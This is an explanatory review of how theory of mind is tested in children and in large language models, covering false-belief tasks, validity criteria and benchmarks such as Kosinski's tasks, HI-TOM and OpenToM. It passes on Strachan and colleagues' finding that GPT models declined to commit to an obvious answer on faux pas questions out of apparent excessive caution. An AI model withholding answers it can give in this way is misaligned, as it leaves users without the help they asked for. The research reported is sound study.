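# Testing theory of mind in large language models: the benchmarks, their reliability, and why results are unstable

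## Theory of mind and how psychologists test for it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to people, and to predict their behaviour from those states. For example, someone uses it when they see a neighbour patting his pockets at his front door and conclude that he wants to get in and has just realised he left his keys somewhere. Psychologists have studied the ability in children since the early 1980s, mostly with short stories about a character who has missed something. Computer scientists now give the same stories, and many new ones, to large language models, which are programs trained on an enormous amount of human writing to continue text. They disagree about what the models' answers are evidence of, and much of their disagreement repeats arguments psychologists had already had about chimpanzees and four-year-olds.

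### The chimpanzee question

The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They had two reasons for the word "theory": nobody can observe a mental state directly, and a system of inferences about such states lets its owner predict what others will do. (The word has drifted since. The neuroscientist François Quesque told The Transmitter that it first meant a naive theory of how minds work and only later came to mean an ability. A collaboration on the field's vocabulary now recommends "mentalizing" instead.)

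Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched four thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to reach bananas that hung too high, lay outside the bars, or sat behind a box. The trainer paused each tape near its end, gave her two photographs, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. Only one photograph showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three mistakes were on the problem in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from the box before moving it.

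Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah had attributed a purpose to the actor, and some knowledge of how to achieve it, but they took simpler explanations seriously. Every object appeared in every scene, so she was not just matching objects. But she might have been completing a familiar sequence, since she had spent her life climbing and reaching for things and had watched a good deal of commercial television. Or she might have picked whatever she would have done herself in the actor's place. They admitted that the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. They did argue that association explains expectations well enough in familiar situations but explains very little in new ones.

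Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Krupenye and colleagues (2016) later reported some evidence from the eye movements of apes watching a person who was mistaken about where to search. Researchers who study children had taken up the question long before either paper.

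### Two false-belief tasks

Sarah could pick the right photograph without considering what the actor believed, because she and the actor faced the same bananas and the same bars. False-belief tasks avoid this problem by giving a character an outdated or mistaken belief about where something is. The child has to answer from that belief, and answering from the facts gives the wrong location.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic version, the unexpected transfer, in 1983. In the story, Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Children are asked where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. According to the abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page reproduces, none of the 3–4-year-olds answered correctly in both of two such stories, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds.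 The 4–6-year-olds had forgotten where the object started out in only about a fifth of their errors, so forgetting was not the main problem.

In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story and acted it out with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to her own box, and Sally returns. Of the 61 children who took this Sally–Anne test, about 85% of the typically developing children and of the children with Down syndrome passed, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children did. Many psychologists took this to mean that autistic people lack a theory of mind. Gernsbacher and Yergeau dispute that reading in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory*, partly because some of the original findings failed to replicate and, in many studies, people's scores on different theory-of-mind tasks were unrelated.

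The other classic task is called unexpected contents. A researcher shows a child a crayon box and asks what is in it. The child says "crayons", and the researcher opens the box to reveal candies. The researcher then asks what Mary, who has never looked inside the box, will think is in it. Young children answer "candies". They also tend to claim that they expected candies before the box was opened.

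*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled the results of 178 studies to examine how children's performance on false-belief tasks changes with age. At 30 months, children answered wrongly more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time, and each further year multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.94, giving about 75% correct at 56 months. Most tasks offered two possible answers, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The youngest children scored much lower because they consistently pointed to where the object really was. From about their fourth birthday, children scored reliably above chance. Transfer and contents tasks were equally hard, and it made no significant difference whether the researcher asked where Maxi would look, what he would think or what he would say. Some changes did help, such as presenting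 the move as a deliberate trick on Maxi, but they helped at every age and did not alter the pattern of improvement with age.

Some researchers think the ability appears much earlier. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) argued that infants in their second year already attribute false beliefs, and that their spontaneous responses show this when direct questions don't. However, Simply Psychology's *What Is Theory Of Mind In Psychology?* reports that large replications and a 2019 meta-analysis found the effects weak and inconsistent. Defenders of early competence are still right that the standard tasks require more than an understanding of false belief. As Bloom and German (2000) explain, the child has to follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both locations before the question about belief arises. A child who understands that people can be wrong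 can still fail at any of these steps.

### Beliefs about beliefs, and subtler stories

Researchers classify belief questions by order, the number of nested mental states that the answer requires. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the dolls Sally and Anne to illustrate this, with "Where will Sally look for her marble?" as a first-order question and "Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble?" as a second-order one.

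In the plain story, both questions have the same answer, the basket. Suppose instead that Sally glances back through the window as she leaves and sees Anne move the marble, without Anne noticing. Sally will look in the box, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is still in the basket, so the second-order answer is "the basket". Children can usually answer second-order questions like this at around six or seven. Premack and Woodruff guessed that about four levels of nesting would make an adult uncomfortable.

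Older children and adults pass the classic tasks too easily for the scores to distinguish between them, so psychologists have written subtler ones. In Francesca Happé's Strange Stories, a character says something that is not literally true, such as a white lie, a bluff or a sarcastic remark, and the test-taker explains why. In faux pas tests, a character unwittingly says something hurtful or awkward, and the test-taker judges whether anyone said something they should not have and whether the speaker knew. In hinting tests, a character drops a hint instead of making a request, and the test-taker explains what the character really meant.

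### What makes a test valid

Quesque and Rossetti reviewed the classic measures of theory of mind in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020). They concluded that most of the tasks do not require participants to represent another person's mental state, and that some do not require them to represent any mental state at all. They proposed two criteria for theory-of-mind tests, which Kim, Sclar and colleagues adopted in *FANTOM* (2023), a conversation-based test for language models.

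The "non-merging" criterion requires that the other person's mental state differ from one's own. Kim and colleagues give the example of two people who both believe a television remote control is on the sofa. If one tells us that the other thinks it is there, we cannot tell whether the speaker is reporting the other's belief or their own. The "mentalizing" criterion requires that no simpler process could explain a correct answer. Recognising joy in a laughing face, for instance, may only require telling one kind of face from another. According to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (2024), false-belief tasks and the Strange Stories meet both criteria, but naming an emotion from a photograph of someone's eyes does not.

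Even a false-belief task meets the mentalizing criterion only if the researcher rules out rules of thumb. Consider a child who reasons: "She didn't see it happen, so she'll get it wrong." With two locations to choose from, getting it wrong means going to the old one, and the child passes every time without any idea of what Sally believes. To catch this, researchers add a true-belief control, a closely matched story in which Sally watches the marble move and therefore knows where it is. A child who always points to the marble's real location passes the control and fails the false-belief story. A child who always points to the old location does the reverse. Only an answer that follows what Sally saw is right both times. (The control is no use alone, since it breaks the non-merging rule: Sally and the child agree about the marble.)

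Researchers first added the true-belief control to check that the youngest children could follow the story. Children under four pass it, but, unexpectedly, they begin to fail it at about the age when they begin to pass false-belief tasks, and they recover only at around eight to ten (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025, *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*). The psychologist William Fabricius interprets this as a sign that they are following a simple rule, that people who can't see an object will look for it in the wrong place. In most control stories, the character watches the object being moved, leaves and comes back, as in the false-belief version. She can't see the object when she returns, so a child following the rule would predict a mistake. Schidelko and Rakoczy instead think the question confuses children. Everyone present saw where the object went, so children old enough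 to wonder why an adult would ask begin to suspect a trick.

They tested 165 children aged four to seven. The most telling condition kept the features that should trigger Fabricius's rule but added another character with a false belief, so that it made sense to ask about the well-informed character. The rule predicts that children will fail here, but they did well. Fabricius answered that the older children had raised the average and that the 4½-year-olds were near chance. In their reply, *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) counted only children who had passed a separate false-belief test, the group the puzzle is about, and found at least 75% correct at every age. That seems the right comparison, though they concede that the analysis was formally exploratory and that children might understand belief and still fall back on the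 rule at times. The dispute matters for test design because a rule of thumb may be enough to pass a false-belief task alone, and an odd question may cause failure on the control.

### Putting the test to a language model

To test a language model, the researcher writes a prompt containing the story, the question and perhaps some instructions, and the model continues the text. Each story normally starts a new conversation, so that nothing carries over from the previous story.

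The prompt may call for a free answer, a choice between options, or a yes or no. Kim and colleagues asked about the same piece of information in several of these formats. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but as Chen and colleagues point out, the letter a model picks does not show whether it understood the question. Free answers are closer to how people use these systems, but a person or another program has to judge them.

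Chance also affects a model's answers. At each step the model assigns a raw score *z* to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one token with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the sampling temperature. When *T* is close to zero, the top-scoring token is nearly always chosen and repeated runs mostly agree. At *T* = 1 the draw follows the model's probabilities, so a model that assigns a 70% probability to "basket" and 30% to "box" will fail the Sally–Anne test on about three runs out of ten.

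The researcher can also ask for a chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps (who was in the room, who saw what) before it answers. These steps become part of the input it uses to compute the answer. Developers train reasoning models to write out such steps without being asked.

The non-merging criterion has to be adapted for language models, which don't watch a scene from a particular position. Kim and colleagues treat the model as an all-knowing observer because its prompt contains the whole conversation, including what people said while one character was out getting coffee. This creates an information asymmetry, in which the model has information that the character lacks. If the model includes that information in its account of what the character believes, it has merged the character's beliefs with its own knowledge. To guard against simpler processes, Kim and colleagues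 also write wrong answers that share many words with the conversation, so a model that relies on matching words will choose incorrectly.

These tests all measure what Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call literal theory of mind, the ability to correctly report or predict another's mental state or behaviour when asked. Functional theory of mind is the ability to choose one's own actions well in light of what another knows, wants or will do. In rock paper scissors, for example, a player uses literal theory of mind to predict that an opponent will play rock again, and functional theory of mind to play paper in response.

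When studying people, psychologists rarely distinguish between the ability to predict what someone will do and the ability to act on that prediction. They assume that a child who can say where Sally will look can also use that understanding in a game of hide-and-seek. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this consistency in a language model. Tests designed for children rest on this assumption and several others.

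The tests also assume that the person taking them has not read about them. Wimmer and Perner's paper had been cited 7,733 times by 2020, and textbooks and websites retell the story of Sally and Anne along with the correct answer. Language models learn from this kind of text. Researchers call it contamination when test items, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data, and some now write all their items from scratch to avoid it. Premack and Woodruff could not rule out a much weaker form of this problem with Sarah. She would have had to generalise from her own climbing and reaching to a stranger's trouble with bananas, whereas a model may have read the exact story, including the ending. Changing the names and the container does not help much if the plot stays the same, so researchers also change the plot.

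Newly written stories can still contain shortcuts, which are surface cues that give away the right answer without reasoning about mental states. Writers include only the details that matter and state them explicitly. Kim and colleagues give the example of a story that states that Carlos did not see the apple move and so does not know where it is, which leaves the reader little to infer.

Psychologists designed their controls for small children, who may forget where the chocolate was, fail to follow the story, or be unable to resist pointing at the chocolate. They ask "Where did Maxi put his chocolate?" and exclude the children who cannot answer. A language model has the whole story in its prompt and will nearly always answer that question correctly, whether it tracks Maxi's beliefs or only recognises a famous plot.

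## Human tests given to language models

Researchers who give a psychological test to a language model usually want to compare it with people, so they mark its answers by the rules psychologists use and report the score alongside one from children or adults. Some take the human score from published studies. Others recruit volunteers to take the same test, which costs more but makes the comparison much easier to defend, because a badly worded question will then confuse people too. The best-known comparisons used models from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but later researchers have reused the designs, along with some of their problems.

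### Forty false-belief tasks

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave eleven models forty false-belief tasks, half unexpected-contents and half unexpected-transfer stories. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories from scratch in August 2021, which reduced the risk that a model had read them in training.

In one contents story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without opening it. The model then has to complete a sentence. In one run, the sentence is about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, which checks that the model has followed the story. In another, Sam calls a friend to say she has just found a bag full of something, and the correct completion is "chocolate".

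Three true-belief controls each remove the reason for Sam's mistake. In one, she looks inside the bag before reading the label; in another, the label is correct; in the third, a cousin phones to tell her what is in the bag, and she believes it. Kosinski then reversed all four stories by swapping the popcorn and the chocolate, to catch models that tend to produce one word regardless of the story. A model solved the task only if it got all sixteen prompts right, two for each of the eight stories. Picking at random between the two words would get all eight belief prompts right in about one task in 256.

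The smaller and older models solved no tasks. GPT-3-davinci-002 (January 2022) solved 5%, GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) each solved 20%, and ChatGPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%. ChatGPT-4 solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks.

These scores are much lower than the ones that first drew attention to the study. In March 2023, when the paper was still titled *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, davinci-002 scored 70%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds. After comments from reviewers, he revised the stories and added the true-belief controls. Davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60% with the revised stories, and then to 20% with the controls, which also required it to recognise when a character was *not* mistaken. ChatGPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%.

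The all-or-nothing rule makes differences between models look bigger than they are. If errors were independent, a model that got 90% of the prompts right would solve about 19% of the tasks (0.9¹⁶), and one that got 98% right would solve about 72%. Real errors cluster, so these figures are rough, but the jump from 20% to 75% may reflect a fairly modest improvement on individual prompts.

Kosinski concluded that ChatGPT-4, which solved 75% of his tasks, matched six-year-old children. The comparison doesn't mean much, because he took the children's scores from the meta-analysis by Wellman, Cross and Watson, where children had answered different questions under easier marking. In one of his transfer controls, John watches Mark move the cat, goes to work and comes home. This sequence confuses many children between four and about eight, so six-year-olds marked by Kosinski's rules might solve far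 fewer than 75% of the tasks. On the other hand, the model's test was easier in one respect, because it did not have to remember the story.

His explanation was more cautious than the original title suggests. He accepted that some correct answers probably came from memory of similar stories or from unknown patterns in the wording. But he thought models might also have begun to track what characters believe, as a by-product of learning to predict text full of people with different beliefs. As evidence, he gave ChatGPT-4 the stories one sentence at a time. Once John had put the cat in the basket, the model gave a probability of about 100% that he would look for it there, and this did not change when Mark moved the cat to the box.

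He also noted that models' scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.98, which he took as a sign of a single underlying ability. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because several of the eleven models scored zero on both kinds and the newest did well on both. Almost any general improvement in language models would therefore produce a high correlation.

### The exchange in PNAS

PNAS published the final version of Kosinski's paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), that autumn. The following July it published a letter in response by Pang, Pang and colleagues, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025). They compared testing models for theory of mind to research on animals, where psychologists have spent decades ruling out simpler explanations and combining different kinds of evidence. They thought Kosinski's controls were a good start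 but wanted researchers to test other explanations, such as associative learning.

Pang and colleagues also suspected that developers had trained or engineered the newer models specifically for theory-of-mind tasks, because the scores had risen so suddenly. They predicted that such a model would attribute false beliefs to characters who had none. For instance, it would still answer that a character was mistaken even if the story said the container was transparent. They also called for tasks with a radically different structure, not just new names and objects.

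The letter offers little evidence for the suspicion of special training beyond the jump in scores, and the scoring rule may account for a good part of that jump. Failing the transparent-container story would not settle the matter either, because a model that had learned the pattern from ordinary text would make the same mistake. Kosinski had already discussed such failures in the original paper, in response to the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who had altered the stories so that davinci-003 failed them. Kosinski argued that the model might simply not understand transparency, and compared it to poor children who failed an intelligence-test question because they didn't know what a regatta was.

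The request for different structures is harder to dismiss because all forty tasks follow one of two plots, and the controls are small changes to those plots. The controls can expose a model that always answers "she's wrong", but they can't show how a model arrives at a correct set of answers.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked for a simpler explanation in the internals of language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found a group of attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the prompt to another) that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared when the story was about an out-of-date photograph instead of a person's out-of-date belief, and even in tasks without natural language. So at least part of how the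 model handles false beliefs is general mismatch detection that isn't specific to minds. A model using such a mechanism could also pass true-belief controls, because the belief in those stories matches the world. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs.

### Five tests and the faux pas puzzle

False belief is only one part of theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, used five tests, covering false beliefs, hints, irony, faux pas and the Strange Stories. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in April 2023 and LLaMA2-70B-Chat that autumn, running each test in fifteen separate chats. They also tested 250 adults, about fifty per test, and follow-up experiments brought the total to 1,907 people.

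Both people and models were nearly perfect on the false belief test. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and Strange Stories, but well below them on faux pas, where GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the tests, outscored people on faux pas, with a perfect score in all but one run.

For every publicly available test, Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items with the same logic and different content, in case GPT-4 had read the published ones. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items, so memory of the exact wording can't explain its scores, although familiarity with the type of story still might. Critics have nevertheless objected that GPT-4 had probably read the published tests. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, repeat the objection and point to ToMBench, a set of questions that other researchers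 wrote from scratch in 2024, on which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

In one story from the study's faux pas test, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. Both GPT models recognised that Jill would be hurt, but they usually answered that the story did not give enough information about what Lisa knew. That is literally true, but people answer no because they find it far more likely that Lisa didn't know.

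Strachan and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the failure. The models might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. They might generate several possibilities without ranking them. Or they might identify the likeliest one and still avoid committing to it. To distinguish between these, the researchers asked the models whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't know. GPT-4 now answered correctly every time, and GPT-3.5 improved a lot. That supports the third explanation, excessive caution.

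In every faux pas story the speaker doesn't know the relevant fact, so a model that attributed ignorance to everyone would get full marks. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In one version the speaker's remark suggested that they didn't know the fact, in another it suggested that they did, and in the third it gave no clue. A new sample of 900 people also took this test.

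Compared with the neutral version, GPT-4 chose "didn't know" more often when the remark suggested ignorance and "knew" more often when it suggested knowledge. It answered that it was unsure in 42 of 90 neutral cases, compared with 6 and 17 in the other two versions. LLaMA2-70B, by contrast, gave much the same answers whether the remark implied knowledge or gave no clue. It probably seemed to outperform people in large part because it tended to attribute ignorance, which the original test scored as correct.

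A second question in the same experiment exposed another bias. The researchers asked whether anyone had said something they should not have said, and these are the percentages of answers that said yes:

| | Faux pas | No clue | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 19 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 15 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 71 | 88 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

LLaMA2-70B reported an offensive remark in every story, including those that had none. The original faux pas test could not have revealed this error, because every story in it contains an offensive remark.

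Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's caution came from training intended to stop it from making unsupported statements. This is plausible, but they could not check it because they had no access to the model's training. They also gave 757 people some of the altered false-belief stories on which GPT models do badly, and the people failed on half of the alterations too. Critics had assumed that these changes would make no difference to anyone with a theory of mind.

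### Children, adults and nested beliefs

Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, gave eleven models the same tests as 73 Dutch and international schoolchildren aged seven to ten. Both groups had to explain their answers, and the researchers marked the explanations by the same rules. Many of the models beat the seven- and eight-year-olds on the first-order Sally–Anne test, but only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so on the second-order version. Overall, models trained to follow instructions did better than models trained only to continue text. Van Duijn and colleagues speculate that instruction training rewards cooperative communication, which involves taking the other party's perspective. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated these tests with reasoning models and found that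 changes to the prompts and stories affected these models less than the earlier ones.

Testing adults requires more deeply nested questions. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote seven stories of about 200 words each, on subjects such as competition at work and marital infidelity. Each story comes with ten true-or-false statements about what characters think, want or feel about each other's mental states, and ten about plain facts, to check comprehension and recall.

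They collected 29,259 responses from adults in the United Kingdom, each to a single statement. Despite the publication date, the models are old: the researchers tested Google's in February 2023 and OpenAI's the following winter. They also seem to count orders differently from most psychologists. They treat "I think you believe" as second order and expect children to manage it at four or five, the age at which children pass the ordinary Sally–Anne test, so their numbers appear to run one higher than usual. These are the percentages of correct answers on the statements about mental states:

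| Order | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 54 |
| 3 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 52 |
| 4 | 82 | 73 | 79 | 57 |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 77 | 59 |
| 6 | 82 | 93 | 71 | 41 |
| All | 90 | 89 | 84 | 52 |

Guessing would give 50%. (LaMDA, another Google model, scored exactly that overall by answering "true" to every statement.)

Street and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-4 exceeds adult performance at sixth order. GPT-4 gave 52 correct answers out of 56 and adults gave 46, but the difference was not significant in the paper's own statistical test. The 56 answers come from only fourteen statements, each presented under four conditions. Adults did significantly better than GPT-4 at fifth order, and there was no significant difference at the other orders.

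For each statement, the researchers took the majority answer among the people who saw it, on average about fifty per condition, as the human answer. The human score of 98% at fifth order therefore means that the majority was nearly always right. Majorities tend to be more accurate than individuals, so a typical adult may get fewer than 98% of such questions right. This makes GPT-4's overall tie with the human score more impressive.

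People's scores fell at fourth order, rose at fifth and fell again at sixth. Street and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a different cognitive process at fifth order. Each order had fourteen statements, so it seems at least as likely that some sets were harder than others, although the researchers found nothing unusual when they checked the fourth-order statements.

### Broader tests and newer models

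By 2026, the classic tests had become too easy to separate good models. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adapted a much wider range of psychological tests and added new ones, for a total of 46 task types and 8,513 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English. It tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. Llama-2 models scored between 45% and 55%, while the best of the late-2025 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%. Scores in the two languages were nearly the same. On the kinds of questions used in earlier benchmarks, the average across all models was most often between 90% and 100%.

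The hard tasks are not the ones an adult would expect. Models did well on emotions, desires and non-literal language. They did worst on perception, where they had to work out what another person can see or otherwise sense. Median accuracy there was only about 20%, and with four options to choose from, guessing would give 25%. A score below chance suggests that models were systematically drawn to the same wrong answers, much as three-year-olds point to where the marble really is. (It can also mean that something is wrong with the answer key.)

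Several other task types gave trouble:

- In the yummy-yucky task, which is about differences in people's tastes, average accuracy was around 60%, compared with about 95% on another test of desires.
- Accuracy on second-order false beliefs was roughly 15% lower than on first-order ones.
- A new task that Tong and colleagues call the synesthetic fallacy had an average of around 50%. They based it on the fable of the blind men and the elephant, and it tests whether a model understands that someone who relies on one sense can get the wrong idea about an object.

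These averages combine models from 2023 with models from 2025, so they overstate how much trouble the newest ones have. Tong and colleagues also required every model to answer with just a letter, which may have held back models that do better when they write out their reasoning first. They still see a real difference between models and people, and connect it to Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things small children find easy.

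The items may be biased in favour of GPT-5.1, which generated most of them from examples the researchers had written and also supplied answers. People then checked everything, and the team revised or discarded items on which the human annotators and GPT-5.1 disagreed. This is a sensible way to find faulty questions, but it may also have removed some good questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong.

Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, examined a single test closely. In one of the Strange Stories, a captured soldier knows that the enemy expects him to lie about where his army's tanks are. He tells them the truth so that they will look in the wrong place. The original text says explicitly that the captors expect a lie and that the prisoner is clever and wants to save his army. Babarczy and colleagues removed these hints in one version, and in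 another kept them but added distractions, such as the prisoner having a concussion.

One study tested five models and thirty Hungarian university students with advanced English. GPT-4o, by far the largest model in the study, did about as well as the students, and neither did significantly worse without the hints. The scores of Gemma 2, LLaMA 3.1 and Phi 3, all much smaller models, fell significantly more than the students' scores did. Distractions didn't lower the models' scores any more than the students'.

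Babarczy and colleagues take GPT-4o's resilience as preliminary evidence that it has something like theory of mind, but their samples are too small to support much. Only about ten students took each version, and the researchers treated five runs of the same model as five separate participants. With so few participants, a real difference between GPT-4o and people could easily go undetected.

Their control stories are also a reason for caution. Both people and GPT-4o had the most trouble with stories about invented animals, which don't require reasoning about minds. In one, animals called "floots" climb so high that the lack of oxygen makes them drowsy, and the reader has to explain how scavengers manage to eat them without hunting. Students averaged 1.52 out of 2 points on these stories and GPT-4o averaged 1.43, while both scored at least 1.84 on the stories about mental states. A good score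 on Strange Stories may therefore depend heavily on a general ability to fill in what a text leaves out.

All these tests use questions about characters in a story. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead tested functional theory of mind by having models and people play games against a computer opponent. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk, and the computer is the employer who decides whether to inspect. The computer adapts to what the player seems to expect.

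In tests between August and October 2025, GPT-5 earned about as much in this game as 67 human players. With ordinary prompts, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less. When the researchers had these models predict the employer's next move before choosing their own, all three improved and GPT-4.1 reached the human level. In a version of rock paper scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 did better than the 184 people who played.

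A higher payoff doesn't always mean a better understanding of the opponent. Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 when it had to make predictions first, yet its predictions were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance. The payoff may have risen partly because players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, whether or not they knew what the employer would do.

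## Stories generated by programs that track beliefs

Writing good false-belief tasks by hand takes a lot of work, and once the tasks are published, later models may be trained on them. Many researchers now have a program write the stories. The program can produce thousands of new stories and work out the right answers, because it keeps a record of what happens and which characters see it.

### How the program works out the answers

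The program keeps a record of where each person and object is, what each character believes about this, and what each character thinks the others believe. It picks an event, checks that it is possible (a character can't leave a room they aren't in), updates the whole record and picks the next event.

Suppose Nadia and Omar are both in the kitchen and know that there is a letter in the drawer. Then five things happen:

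| Event | In the kitchen | Letter is in | Nadia thinks | Omar thinks | Omar thinks Nadia thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | both | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| 1. Nadia leaves | Omar | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| 2. Omar moves the letter to a tin; Nadia secretly watches through the window | Omar | tin | tin | tin | drawer |
| 3. Omar leaves | nobody | tin | tin | tin | drawer |
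| 4. Nadia comes back | Nadia | tin | tin | tin | drawer |
| 5. Nadia moves the letter to her bag | Nadia | bag | bag | tin | drawer |

Let *W* be the people openly present at a move and *S* any secret watchers. When someone moves the letter to a new place *c*, the program makes these changes and leaves everything else alone:

- The letter is now in *c*.
- Everyone in *W* or *S* believes it is in *c*.
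- Everyone in *W* or *S* believes that everyone in *W* believes it is in *c*.

In event 2, Nadia is in *S* but not in *W*. Her own belief therefore changes, but Omar's belief about her belief doesn't.

The program writes each question by putting names into a fixed sentence, and it reads the answer off the last row. Here the three answers are that the letter is in the bag, that Omar will look in the tin, and that Omar thinks Nadia will look in the drawer. A model that always gives the real location, or always gives the original one, will get only one of the three right.

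The program's rules determine what the characters believe, without human judgment, so the answers are as reliable as the rules. Some of the rules' assumptions are ones a reader might not share. Under the rules, a character who doesn't see a change believes there hasn't been one, but Omar could easily suspect that Nadia has come back and found the letter.

### Templates, nesting and motives

In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) gave generated stories of this kind to neural networks with an added memory. All of the networks failed, and they did worse when the stories included irrelevant sentences. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019) then found in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* that a network could solve the existing tests without theory of mind because of regularities in the data. Their replacement,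 ToMi, also builds stories from sentence templates, but the program discards stories until it has equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief ones.

ToMi's stories are still very simple, with about nine lines and two containers, so a model that can rule out one container has the answer. The scores are also hard to interpret. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini scored 71% on ToMi and the larger GPT-4o only 62%. The smaller model is unlikely to understand beliefs better, so something else, such as the wording or the automatic marking, probably affects the score.

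*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests beliefs up to the fourth order. Each story has five characters and about seven containers, with one question at each order from zero ("Where is the pear really?") to four. In half of the stories, characters also give each other false information about where an object is. A listener believes the speaker only if the speaker left the room after the listener did and so might have seen something the listener missed. The prompt states this rule. Without it, the questions would have no definite answers, because people could reasonably disagree about who would believe whom.

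He et al. report joint accuracy, which counts a third-order answer only if the model also answered the questions at orders zero, one and two correctly. In June 2023, GPT-4's ordinary accuracy was 58%, or 60% with a chain of thought, but its joint accuracy fell from nearly perfect at order zero to nearly zero at order four. It seemed to answer easier questions in place of hard ones. About 60% of its fourth-order answers matched its first-order answer for the same story, whereas the correct answers matched only 22% of the time. In tests by Lu et al. two years later, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 reached about 70% ordinary accuracy.

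Template sentences don't read much like ordinary writing. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) kept a fixed plot but had GPT-4 write the sentences. Their test, BigToM, uses a causal template with slots for the setting, for what the character wants, does, sees and believes, and for an event that changes the situation. The settings include a busy coffee shop and a Japanese village with a pearl diver. Whether the character notices the event determines the right answer. The researchers filled 200 templates and made 25 versions of each, or 5,000 items in total. Some items ask what the character now believes, some ask what she will do, and others describe what she does and ask what she must have believed. BigToM has no event-by-event record, so a labeled answer is correct only if GPT-4's sentences follow the template.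 Researchers have since found wrong labels among the items.

Characters in ToMi and Hi-ToM move objects for no reason. In *OpenToM* (2024), Xu, Zhao and colleagues gave characters personalities and preferences that explain the moves, and had a language model write the stories. Some of the questions are about where a character thinks an object is. Others are about whether the character thinks a container has become fuller or an object easier to reach, and about the character's attitude to the move.

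Scores on OpenToM depend heavily on which questions researchers use. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) left out the attitude questions and balanced the correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 55%, with 76% on first-order location questions and 43% on second-order ones. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested the same model on a different selection of questions and reported 40.5%.

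### Searching for stories that models fail

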